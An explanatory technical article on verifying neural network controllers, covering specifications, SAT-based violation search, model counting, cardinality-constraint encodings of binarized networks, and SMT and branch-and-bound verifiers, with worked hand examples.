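# Model Counting and SAT-Based Verification of Neural Network Controllers

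## Does a violation exist, and how common are violations?

A neural network controller, or learned controller, is a trained neural network that maps sensor readings or state estimates to an action, such as a turn advisory for an aircraft or a dose for an insulin pump. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs look right on examples or earn a high reward in simulation. The resulting mapping exists only as those weights, which may number in the thousands or millions, and not as rules written by an engineer. Formally verifying a learned controller means proving mathematically that it meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers.

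Testing cannot show that a network has no violations, because a test covers only the input the tester chose, while the requirement concerns every admissible input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) makes this common argument for cars, avionics and medical software. In practice, a network can score well on a large test set and still react wrongly when its input changes slightly, as Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*.

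Once engineers have fixed the requirement, they can ask whether any input makes the controller break it, and how many inputs do. They can answer the first question with methods built on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) and the second with model counting. If they know how likely each input is, they can use weighted model counting to calculate the probability of a failure. Anyone who has to approve a controller needs to know which of these answers they can get for it, how much computation each requires, and how much it supports a claim that the controller is safe.

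### What a specification contains

Proving that a network is correct requires a definition of "correct", which is hard to write for many networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that sorts pictures of animals. A mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog would be extremely hard to write, and anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Controllers are often easier to specify because many of their inputs are physical quantities, such as distance or speed, so a designer can at least describe some situations in which a particular action would be wrong.

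A specification of this kind has two parts. The precondition P picks out the inputs that the requirement is about, and the postcondition Q describes the acceptable outputs for those inputs. If f is the function that the network computes, the specification has the form that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give as standard:

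for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

A violation is an input x that meets the precondition P and makes the network f break the postcondition Q, written P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". An input outside the precondition is never a violation, so a designer can make a specification easier to meet by narrowing P, but a proof of the narrower specification guarantees less.

Authors use the letter Q differently. Marzari and colleagues use it for the bad outcome, so in their paper a violation satisfies both P and Q. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar convention, in which the specification files in the field's annual competition define the counterexample rather than the requirement.

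Local robustness, the most widely studied specification, has the same form. For a sample x₀ that the network classifies correctly, the precondition is that x lies within distance ε of x₀, and the postcondition is that the network assigns x the same class as x₀.

None of this accounts for time. The form constrains a single decision, but a controller makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the state from which the next one starts. Bollig's example of a requirement that involves time is that whenever some variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls back below it. To check such a requirement, an engineer has to analyze the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the aircraft, patient or machine it acts on.

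### A controller with three signals

One example small enough to check by hand is a controller with three binary inputs. Input x3 is 1 when an intruding aircraft is in range, and x1 and x2 come from two further detectors, each of which outputs 1 when it confirms the intruder. The trained network raises an alert exactly when an intruder is in range and at least one of these detectors confirms it, that is, when x3 ∧ (x1 ∨ x2) is true. The specification is stricter and requires an alert whenever x3 = 1.

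The aircraft story is only for illustration, but the function comes from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019). The paper shows a small binarized network that computes this function and a tampered version that outputs 1 only when x1 ∧ x3 is true. In a binarized network, the weights and neuron outputs take only two values, so the whole network is a Boolean function. Below, the original network is controller A and the tampered one is controller B.

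| x1 | x2 | x3 | Precondition met? | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no alert | no alert |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | **no alert (violation)** | **no alert (violation)** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no alert | no alert |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | alert | **no alert (violation)** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no alert | no alert |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | alert | alert |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no alert | no alert |
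| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | alert | alert |

The table shows whether a violation exists and how common violations are for both controllers. But such a table quickly becomes too large to use, because n binary signals give 2ⁿ rows. Baluta and colleagues consider networks with hundreds of input bits, and even a hundred bits give about 10³⁰ rows.

### Formulas, models and counts

Solvers avoid the table by working on a Boolean formula, an expression that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". The standard layout is conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of variables or their negations. A model of a formula is an assignment of values to its variables that makes the formula true. This meaning comes from logic and is unrelated to trained networks. A formula is satisfiable if it has at least one model and unsatisfiable if it has none, and its model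 count is the number of models it has. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, give the example (p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (q ∨ ¬p), which is true exactly when p and q have the same value, so it is satisfiable and its model count is 2.

To check controller A, one writes a formula whose models are the controller's violations. It joins the precondition to the negated postcondition:

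x3 ∧ ¬(x3 ∧ (x1 ∨ x2))

In CNF this becomes

x3 ∧ (¬x3 ∨ ¬x1) ∧ (¬x3 ∨ ¬x2)

A solver can work through these three clauses without listing any rows. The first clause forces x3 = 1. Then the second clause holds only if x1 = 0, and the third only if x2 = 0. So (0,0,1) is the only model.

A SAT-based check stops at the first model it finds. For controller A, it returns "satisfiable" and the violation (0,0,1), and an engineer can feed that input to the network and confirm that no alert appears. A model counter has to account for every model, and for controller A it returns 1. Four inputs meet the precondition x3 = 1, so the violation rate, the share of those inputs that are violations, is 1/4, or 25%.

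The formula for controller B is the shorter x3 ∧ (¬x3 ∨ ¬x1). Again x3 must be 1 and x1 must be 0, but x2 appears in no clause, so it can take either value. The formula has two models, (0,0,1) and (0,1,1), and the violation rate is 50%. A SAT-based check of B may well return the same result as for A, "satisfiable" with the input (0,0,1).

Marzari and colleagues define the violation rate as the number of violations divided by the number of inputs that meet the precondition, which gives 1/4 for controller A. Baluta and colleagues divide by all 2ⁿ inputs to get a probability, which gives 1/8. If all eight inputs are equally likely, 1/4 is the chance of a missed alert given that an intruder is in range, and 1/8 is the chance that an intruder is in range and the controller misses it. Both numbers are correct, so anyone comparing results from different papers has to check which denominator each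 paper uses.

### Tools that answer the existence question

Most neural network verifiers check whether a violation exists but don't measure how common violations are. A SAT solver looks for a model (a satisfying assignment) of a Boolean formula, which suits binarized networks. Real-valued networks also require arithmetic, so their verifiers can use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends SAT solving with theories such as linear arithmetic. Branch-and-bound verifiers instead compute bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to determine whether a violation exists, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the process.

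These tools work very differently but return almost the same kinds of results. At VNN-COMP, NeuralSAT, which adapts the clause learning of SAT and SMT solvers, competes on the same instances as α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier. Each instance consists of a network, a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that the specification holds or for finding a valid counterexample. It gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, and the number of counterexamples that exist does not affect the score.

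α,β-CROWN came first in 2026 and, according to Ladner and colleagues, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or about 94%. It found a violation in 1,182 of the settled instances and reported that none exists in the other 1,982. The result is impressive, though the competing teams had voted on which benchmarks the track would contain. The 94% rate does not predict how well the tool would do on a particular controller from outside the track.

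A claimed violation is also easier for an outsider to check than a claim that none exists. The violation is an input, so anyone can run the network on it and see whether the claim is true, up to rounding errors in the arithmetic. When a tool reports that no violation exists, an outsider has no such test and must either trust the tool or ask for a certificate, a record of the computation that a separate, simpler program can check. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its organizers name them as a longer-term goal.

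### Who needs which answer

An engineer who wants a guarantee needs to know whether a violation exists, and wants the answer to be "unsatisfiable". That result covers every input in the precondition, including those no tester would think of. Counting then adds nothing, because the count is zero regardless of how likely each input is.

Controllers A and B both get the verdict "satisfiable", so it doesn't help someone choose between them. The counts do help, because A has one violation and B has two. A's only violation is also a violation of B, so A is at least as good as B no matter how often each input comes up in service. The violations of two real networks usually won't overlap this way. Each network may fail on inputs where the other works, and then ranking them by raw counts assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

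The same assumption affects how accurately 25% estimates controller A's failure rate. If at least one detector nearly always confirms a real intruder, (0,0,1) is rare and the true rate of missed alerts is far below 25%. If both detectors are unreliable, the rate may be higher. Weighted model counting addresses this by giving each input its own probability, but those probabilities must be known.

Checking whether a violation exists does not show how common violations are. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and whose output should never fall below zero. The input (1,0) produces −5, so an existence check reports a violation and stops. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 101 × 101 = 10,201 inputs are violations, a rate of 87.7%. A network with only one violation on the grid would have received the same result. They also suggest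 other uses for the count, such as training a network to reduce its number of violations. With a full list of the violations, and not just their number, one could also build a shield that blocks the controller's unsafe actions.

Baluta and colleagues argue that, for many purposes, whether a violation exists is the wrong thing to check. Training is a random process, and designers usually claim that their network behaves well with high probability, not always. Finding one bad input doesn't refute that claim. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, agree that a yes-or-no answer may be uninformative when everyone expects a yes.

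This argument applies mainly to classifiers and only partly to controllers. A trained network can be expected to misclassify some images close to one it classifies correctly. But if a controller fails to alert when an intruder is in range, its designer would want to find and remove that defect even if it were the only one. A low count is also little reassurance if the one bad input occurs on every flight.

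### NP and #P

In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does this formula have a model?" is such a question, because a computer can check a proposed model just by substituting its values into the formula.

#P, pronounced "sharp P", is the class of the corresponding counting questions: how many such pieces of evidence are there? Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1979, in an article on computing the permanent of a matrix, and model counting, also written #SAT, is one of its hardest members.

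Counting violations is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is above zero. Zhang and colleagues report that counting is widely believed to be significantly harder. Experiments by Yang and colleagues give a first idea of the difference in practice. They built a solver and a counter for binarized networks that certify their results, and ran both on robustness queries. They obtained fully certified results for 99% of the existence queries and 86% of the counting queries, compared with 62% and 4% for the best earlier methods. The counts are approximate, and each lies within a chosen factor of the true count with a chosen probability.

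## Turning a network and its specification into a formula

The three-clause formula for controller A started from a known function, but for a trained network, an engineer has to build the formula from the weights, neuron by neuron. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed how to do this without approximation for binarized networks in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017). To their knowledge, this was the first time an exact Boolean encoding had been used to verify a deep network, although a second group independently proposed one at about the same time.

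The complete formula joins the precondition and the negated postcondition, as before, to a part N that describes the network:

P(x) ∧ N(x, y) ∧ ¬Q(y)

N(x, y) is true exactly when the network outputs y on input x, and most of the work goes into this part.

### From a neuron to a cardinality constraint

Inside a binarized network, each signal is +1 or −1, with +1 representing "true". A neuron processes its n incoming signals in three steps. The linear layer multiplies each signal by a weight of +1 or −1, sums the results and adds a bias b. Batch normalization then subtracts μ from this sum, divides by σ, multiplies by α and adds γ, four constants fixed after training. Finally, the sign function outputs +1 (the neuron "fires") if the result is at least zero, and −1 otherwise.

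Baluta and colleagues work through these steps for the first neuron of the network that serves here as controller A. Its three weights are all +1, and its constants are b = −2, μ = −0.37, σ = 1, α = 0.8 and γ = 2. If s1, s2 and s3 are the incoming signals, the neuron fires when

0.8 × (s1 + s2 + s3 − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0

Moving the constants to the right-hand side gives

s1 + s2 + s3 ≥ −0.87

A Boolean formula needs variables that are 0 or 1, so the next step replaces each s with 2x − 1. The left-hand side becomes 2(x1 + x2 + x3) − 3, and the condition becomes

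x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1.065

The sum on the left is a whole number, so it is at least 1.065 exactly when it is at least 2. Rounding the threshold up to 2 is therefore exact, although Baluta and colleagues call it an approximation. The neuron fires when at least two of its three inputs are true. Substituting back confirms this, since the normalized value is −0.104 with one true input and 1.496 with two.

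Every neuron of a binarized network reduces to a rule of this kind, called a cardinality constraint:

v ⇔ (l1 + l2 + … + ln ≥ k)

Here v is the neuron's output and each l is a literal, meaning a variable or its negation. A weight of −1 turns x into ¬x. When α is positive, moving the constants to the right gives a threshold T = μ − b − γσ/α for the signals, and k is (T + n)/2 rounded up. When α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the neuron fires when at most a certain number of literals are true, or equivalently, when at least a certain number of their negations are true.

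*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two neurons. One has weights 1, −1 and 1, with T = 0, so k is 1.5 rounded up to 2, and the neuron fires when at least two of x1, ¬x2 and x3 are true. The other has weights −1, −1 and 1, with T = −3, so k = 0. It fires on every input, so a constant can replace it in the formula.

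Controller A has five hidden neurons, v1 to v5, and one output neuron, y, which is true when the controller raises an alert.

| Neuron | Fires exactly when | Inputs (x1, x2, x3) on which it does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 | (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) |
| v2 | x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 1 | (0,1,0) |
| v3 | ¬x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1 | (1,0,0) |
| v4 | x1 + x2 + ¬x3 ≥ 1 | (0,0,1) |
| v5 | ¬x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 1 | (1,1,0) |
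| y | v1 + v2 + v3 + v4 + v5 ≥ 5 | all five inputs listed above |

The three remaining inputs, (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), are the ones on which x3 ∧ (x1 ∨ x2) is true, so the constraints compute the right function. Baluta and colleagues also print another version of the constraint for v5, ¬x1 + x2 + ¬x3 ≥ 1, which would suppress the alert on (1,0,1) and so contradicts their truth table.

A controller that chooses among several actions computes a score for each and picks the highest. Comparing two scores in a binarized network also gives a cardinality constraint. *BDD4BNN* (2021), a framework for analyzing binarized networks, uses s − 1 of these comparisons for each of s possible outputs. A controller with five turn advisories would need 5 × 4 = 20 comparisons.

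### Encoding the specification

For controller A, the specification adds two clauses, the precondition x3 and the negated postcondition ¬y. For local robustness, if distance is the number of flipped bits, the precondition is another cardinality constraint, which requires that at most a given number of bits differ from the sample.

The precondition also has to exclude bit patterns that don't correspond to any real input. Baluta and colleagues store a five-category feature in three bits, and their specification rules out the three of eight patterns that are unused. Otherwise, an existence check might return a violation that can never occur, and a count would include every such pattern.

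Sensor readings must be converted to bits before these methods apply. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues put a layer in front of the network that reduces each pixel of an image to one bit. They then count patterns of these bits, and two patterns may correspond to very different numbers of original images.

### From cardinality constraints to clauses

A standard SAT solver accepts only clauses. Clauses can express "at least k of n literals are true" without new variables by requiring a true literal in every group of n − k + 1. This takes three clauses for the first neuron, one for each pair of inputs, but would take about 10⁵⁹ for a neuron with 200 inputs and k = 100.

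Encoders avoid this by adding helper variables that store intermediate results. A sequential counter goes through the literals in order and keeps a running total. Its helper r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true:

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (li ∧ r(i−1, j−1))

In words, the total has reached j after i literals if it had already reached j after i − 1 literals, or if it had reached j − 1 by then and literal i is true. The neuron's output v is then equivalent to r(n, k).

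After simplification, the first neuron of controller A needs only two helpers. One, p, is true when x1 or x2 is true, and the other, q, is true when both are:

p ⇔ x1 ∨ x2

q ⇔ x1 ∧ x2

v1 ⇔ q ∨ (x3 ∧ p)

These three lines become ten clauses. Neurons v2 to v5 are plain ORs and take four clauses each, the output neuron takes six, and the specification adds two. The whole formula has 34 clauses and 11 variables, compared with three of each in the version derived by hand. The larger formula's only model is the same violation as before, with x1 = x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. In it, v1, v4, p, q and y are false and the other neurons are true.

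Baluta and colleagues instead use a sorting circuit called a cardinality network. Each comparator in it takes two bits a and b and outputs a ∨ b followed by a ∧ b, which moves any true bit to the front. Enough comparators sort all n literals, so the k-th output is true exactly when at least k literals are true. *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (2018) uses the same circuits for binarized networks that predict how a system's state changes, because a smaller formula takes less time to build and solve.

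### Why counting needs a stricter encoding

An existence check only requires the encoded formula to be satisfiable exactly when the original is, which makes the two formulas equisatisfiable. Counting requires more, because helper variables can add models.

Take the formula (a ∧ b) ∨ c. It has five models: four in which c is true, and one in which a and b are true and c is false. To put it into clauses, an encoder might introduce a helper t for a ∧ b and write

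(¬t ∨ a) ∧ (¬t ∨ b) ∧ (t ∨ c)

The first two clauses mean "if t, then a" and "if t, then b". The new formula is equisatisfiable with the original but has six models. If t is true, then a and b must be true and c is free, which gives two models. If t is false, then c must be true and a and b are free, which gives four. The assignment a = b = c = 1 appears in both groups, because no clause forces t to be true when a ∧ b is.

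Adding the missing clause, t ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b, restores the count to five because a, b and c then determine t. Ignoring t and counting only the distinct combinations of a, b and c, which gives the projected count, also yields five.

The same thing happens with controller B, whose first neuron has the constraint x1 + x3 ≥ 2. Baluta and colleagues encode it with a single comparator and require its second output to be true. Only x1 = x3 = 1 satisfies the constraint, but their clauses leave the comparator's first output free, so the formula has two models. Projecting onto x1 and x3 gives the correct count of one. In a larger formula, an input that leaves m helper variables free is counted 2ᵐ times. Because m can vary between inputs, no single correction factor would fix the total.

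Baluta and colleagues define the property that an encoding needs for projection to work, which they call equi-witnessability. Let φ be a formula over a set of variables X, and let ψ be its encoding over X and some helpers. Then φ is equi-witnessable to ψ if two conditions hold:

(a) For every model of φ, some choice of helper values turns it into a model of ψ.

(b) Dropping the helper values from any model of ψ leaves a model of φ.

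Under these conditions, the number of models of φ equals the projected count of ψ onto X. To prove this, let M be the set of models of φ, and let R be the set of assignments left after dropping the helper values from the models of ψ. By condition (a), every member of M is in R. By condition (b), every member of R is in M, so the two sets are equal and have the same size.

They also prove that joining equi-witnessable encodings with "and" produces another equi-witnessable encoding, provided that no two of them share a helper variable. An encoder can therefore handle one neuron at a time and combine the results.

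Projection cannot repair an encoding that fails condition (b), so each neuron needs the full equivalence. Suppose an encoder kept only one direction of the constraint for v1, "if v1 is true, then at least two inputs are true". Then v1 could be false on (1,1,1), which would make y false, so (1,1,1) would satisfy the formula and count as a violation even though controller A raises an alert there. All four inputs with x3 = 1 would count as violations, and an existence check could also return a false violation.

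Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues also write equivalences throughout their sequential counter, so the inputs determine every helper variable and an ordinary model count is correct. Baluta and colleagues prove only equi-witnessability for their sorting circuits, so they have to count models projected onto the inputs.

### How large the formula gets

According to Yang and colleagues, a neuron with n inputs adds on the order of n variables and n clauses, so m such neurons add on the order of n × m of each. Even a network of a few hundred neurons can produce millions of variables and clauses, which is a serious difficulty for both SAT solvers and model counters.

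These numbers depend considerably on the choice of circuit. A sequential counter uses about n × k helpers per neuron, so a layer of 200 neurons with n = 200 inputs each and k = 100 needs about four million. A cardinality network needs on the order of n(log k)² variables and clauses per neuron. Circuits that add up the true literals as binary numbers need only on the order of n, but Baluta and colleagues have not proved that these are equi-witnessable, though they suspect so. Their largest formulas had about 3.5 million variables, although the networks had at most about a hundred input bits.

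Some newer solvers avoid most of this growth by handling cardinality constraints directly, as Jia and Rinard (2020) do in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. Another option is to train a network that gives a smaller formula. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues let weights be zero as well as ±1, since a zero weight removes a literal from its constraint. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the number of nonzero weights fell from 623,000 to 32,000, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 96.4%. The average formula for a robustness query had 63,000 variables and 224,000 clauses. Without zero weights, their attempts timed out or, more often, ran out of memory.

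They reduced the formula further, to 42,000 variables and 146,000 clauses, by also training the network so that more neurons keep the same output across all the inputs under consideration. Each such neuron becomes a constant in the formula. These savings are large, but they require retraining the controller and deploying the new one.

### Real-valued networks

Most controllers are not binarized. In a ReLU network, a neuron computes a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs z = max(0, a), where both are real numbers. A formula for such a network uses linear real arithmetic, which combines linear equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The weighted sum is already linear, and the maximum becomes a choice between two cases:

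(a ≥ 0 ∧ z = a) ∨ (a < 0 ∧ z = 0)

If the precondition and the negated postcondition are linear, choosing a case for every neuron leaves only linear constraints, and linear programming can quickly decide whether they have a solution. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues mention earlier work on networks with 300 ReLU neurons, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

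Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, write the same choice with a variable β that is either 0 or 1. It requires a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the sum a:

z ≥ a

z ≥ 0

z ≤ a − L(1 − β)

z ≤ Uβ

If β = 1, the first and third lines force z = a, and the second then requires a ≥ 0. If β = 0, the second and fourth lines force z = 0, and the first then requires a ≤ 0. For example, if a = x1 − x2 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then L = −1 and U = 1. Here β = 1 selects the inputs with x1 ≥ x2, and β = 0 those with x1 ≤ x2. When L > 0 or U < 0, only one case is possible and the neuron needs no split.

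Each ReLU neuron adds only a few constraints, so these formulas stay far smaller than the clause encodings. However, they describe exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its results. They are also poorly suited to model counting, because a violation region in real-valued inputs usually contains infinitely many points. One has to either count violations on a finite grid of inputs or measure the region's volume.

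### Binarizing a controller changes its violations

Binarizing a real-valued controller produces a network that is easier to count over but computes a different function, so the violations counted may not be those of the original controller.

Binarizing a controller's weights, or replacing each with its sign, can create violations of the specification as well as remove them. For example, a single-neuron controller might raise an alert when 0.9s1 + 0.2s2 + 0.2s3 ≥ 0, where each signal is +1 or −1. The first weight is larger than the other two combined, so the controller alerts exactly when s1 = +1. The binarized version alerts when s1 + s2 + s3 ≥ 0, which is true when at least two signals are +1. If the specification requires an alert whenever s1 = +1, the original has no violations, but the binarized version fails when s1 is the only positive signal. If the specification instead requires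 an alert whenever s2 and s3 are both +1, the original fails when s1 is the only negative signal, and the binarized version has no violations.

In practice, engineers train a binarized network rather than just rounding the original network's weights. Training can bring its behavior closer to the original's but doesn't guarantee that the two agree. Lazarus and Kochenderfer trained binarized versions of a controller for ACAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and checked a simplified version of one safety property.

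| Network | Loss | Time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued | 1203.44 | 41.44 | holds |
| Binarized, full-precision inputs | 2174.43 | 2.37 | violated |
| Binarized, 8-bit inputs | 1634.25 | 5.73 | holds |

The paper's text doesn't fully agree with these results. It mentions versions with full-precision inputs and reports that "neither satisfied the property", where "neither" could include the real-valued network. Either way, two binarized versions of the same controller received opposite verdicts, so neither verdict can replace a check of the original.

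Lazarus and Kochenderfer conclude that binarized networks are well suited to be the controllers in safety-critical systems. If the binarized network itself is deployed, a proof or count applies to it directly. Verification is then faster, but the engineer has to accept a higher loss, the error that training tries to minimize. The evidence for this speedup in controllers is weak because it comes from a single query.

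## Searching for one violation: SAT, SMT and branch and bound

Once an engineer has turned the network and the negated specification into a formula, a verifier has to find one model of it or prove that it has none. This problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*), and the time exact methods need grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Verifiers are still fast on many networks because they usually reason about large sets of inputs rather than single inputs, and discard a set as soon as they can prove that it contains no violation.

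### Clause learning in binarized networks

For a binarized network, a SAT solver builds up an assignment variable by variable, using a procedure called conflict-driven clause learning:

1. Propagate: set every variable whose value follows from the values chosen so far.
2. Decide: if nothing more follows and some variables are still open, pick one and guess its value.
3. Learn: if the guesses contradict a constraint, trace the contradiction back to the values that caused it and add a clause that forbids this combination.
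4. Backtrack: undo guesses until the new clause forces a variable, and return to step 1.

The solver stops when every variable has a value, which gives a model, or when it meets a contradiction with no guesses left to undo, which proves that no model exists.

When all but one of the literals in an ordinary clause are false, propagation sets the last one to true. Jia and Rinard's solver for binarized networks, MiniSatCS, also propagates through a neuron's cardinality constraint, v ⇔ (l1 + l2 + … + ln ≥ k), without first translating it into clauses. Yang and colleagues describe its rules, which amount to the following.

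| What the solver knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| k of the literals are true | v is true |
| n − k + 1 of the literals are false | v is false |
| v is true and n − k of the literals are false | the remaining literals are true |
| v is false and k − 1 of the literals are true | the remaining literals are false |

The second rule holds because only k − 1 literals could still be true. To apply such rules quickly, Yang and colleagues' solver stores the counts of true and open literals for each neuron. If v is true and the two counts add up to less than k, the solver has reached a contradiction.

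Controller A is small enough to work through by hand. Its violation formula now has six cardinality constraints and the two facts x3 = 1 and y = 0, instead of 34 clauses.

The solver starts by propagating x3 = 1. Neurons v2, v3 and v5 each contain x3 and need only one true literal, so they fire. Propagation forces nothing else, so the solver guesses x1 = 1. Now v1 has two true literals and v4 has one, so both fire. With all five hidden neurons firing, y must be true, but the formula requires it to be false.

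Tracing this contradiction back leads to x1 and x3 and to no other input. The solver therefore learns the clause

¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ y

which means that the controller always raises an alert when x1 and x3 are both 1. The solver undoes its guess, and because x3 = 1 and y = 0, the new clause forces x1 = 0. It then guesses x2 = 1, runs into the same contradiction and learns ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ y, which forces x2 = 0. This time v1 and v4 stay silent, y is false as required, and the solver returns the violation (0,0,1). Had it guessed x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 at the start, it would have found the same violation without learning anything. The order of the guesses affects the running time but not the verdict.

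Learned clauses matter more in larger networks. Suppose a controller has 100 input bits and the solver reaches a contradiction after 30 guesses, but only three input bits caused it. The learned clause then has three input literals and excludes one eighth of all inputs, about 1.6 × 10²⁹, although the solver had tried only one combination of guesses.

If a weaker specification requires an alert from controller A only when x1 and x3 are both 1, the formula contains the facts x1 = 1, x3 = 1 and y = 0. Propagation alone produces a contradiction, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" without guessing, which proves that no violation exists.

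This method is sound because every learned clause follows from the formula and so never removes a model. It is also complete because there are finitely many assignments and the solver never returns to one it has excluded. If the solver runs out of time, though, the engineer does not learn whether the controller is safe.

According to Yang and colleagues, propagating directly through cardinality constraints lets the method handle networks with thousands of neurons. But it also makes the solver more complicated. While developing certificates for their solver, they found and fixed a bug in the part that tracks these constraints, a kind of error that a proof of the method's soundness does not rule out.

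### Linear programs with delayed case splits

Real-valued networks need a different search, because a true-or-false guess does not determine the value of a real number. Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, in 2017. Marabou is its successor. Both are SMT solvers that combine linear programming with case distinctions, which they delay as long as possible.

The neuron z = max(0, x1 − x2) from the previous section can illustrate this, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose the controller's output is

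y = x1 − z + 0.3

and the specification requires y > 0. A violation is then an input with y ≤ 0.

Reluplex begins by ignoring the maximum. It writes a for x1 − x2 and treats z as a separate variable between 0 and 1, which leaves only linear constraints. A linear programming solver quickly finds a solution, for example x1 = x2 = 0, a = 0, z = 0.3 and y = 0. In the real network, z would be max(0, 0) = 0, so this solution is not a real violation.

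The solver tries to repair the solution. Setting z to 0 raises y to 0.3, which breaks the requirement y ≤ 0, so it has to change other values in turn. Often a few repairs lead to a solution that respects every neuron. Here they cannot, and after a fixed number of attempts the solver splits the neuron into its two cases:

- If a ≥ 0, then z = a and y = x2 + 0.3.
- If a ≤ 0, then z = 0 and y = x1 + 0.3.

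In both cases y is at least 0.3, so neither linear program has a solution with y ≤ 0. This proves that the controller has no violation.

Delaying the splits saves work because many neurons never need to be split. If a linear program has no solution after the solver has split 20 of 300 neurons, the solver has ruled out all 2²⁸⁰ combinations of cases for the other 280 at once.

The solver returns either an input that violates the specification or the verdict "unsatisfiable", unless it times out, which leaves the question open. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues classify Marabou as sound and complete. The search involves only finitely many combinations of cases, and linear programming can decide each of them, at least in exact arithmetic.

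### Bounding the output over a box

The most successful verifiers of recent years avoid solving a linear program at every step. α,β-CROWN computes a guaranteed lower bound on the output over a box of inputs, which is the set of points where each input lies between given limits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the task as proving F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. F can be a single output, the difference between two action scores, or an expression that also contains a model of the controlled system.

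The verifier looks for a linear function that never exceeds F on the box. The linear function's minimum is easy to compute, because each input with a positive coefficient takes its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient takes its upper limit. If this minimum is above zero, F is positive on the whole box.

In the example, F is the output y, and a = x1 − x2 lies between L = −1 and U = 1. The graph of z = max(0, a) has a kink at zero, but a straight line through its two end points lies on or above it everywhere in between:

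z ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L) = (a + 1)/2

Putting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ x1 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + 0.3 = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.2

Both coefficients are positive, so the lower bound is smallest at x1 = x2 = 0, where it equals −0.2. The true minimum of y is 0.3, so the bound is too loose to prove the specification. It is still tighter than bounding x1 and z separately, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7.

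A negative bound does not prove that a violation exists either. When the verifier runs the network at (0,0), the output is 0.3, which is safe. The result is therefore inconclusive, and the verifier splits the box. On a smaller box, *a* covers a smaller range, so the straight line fits the ReLU more closely.

| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Range of a | Upper line for z | Lower bound on y | Outcome |
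|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | (a + 1)/2 | −0.2 | split x1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | (2a + 1)/3 | 0.133 | safe |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | (a + 1)/3 | −0.033 | split x2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0.3 | safe |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | (2a + 1)/4 | 0.05 | safe |

Three safe boxes cover all inputs, so this run of branch and bound proves that the controller has no violation.

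It could have split the neuron instead of the box. The network is linear in each of the cases a ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and both give the exact bound of 0.3. Halving input ranges works well when there are only a few inputs, as in many controllers. An image has thousands, and halving each one just once would produce far too many boxes. The verifier PyRAT, for example, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

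If the constant in the example were −0.1 instead of 0.3, running the network at (0,0) would give y = −0.1. That is a violation, and the search would end there without splitting anything.

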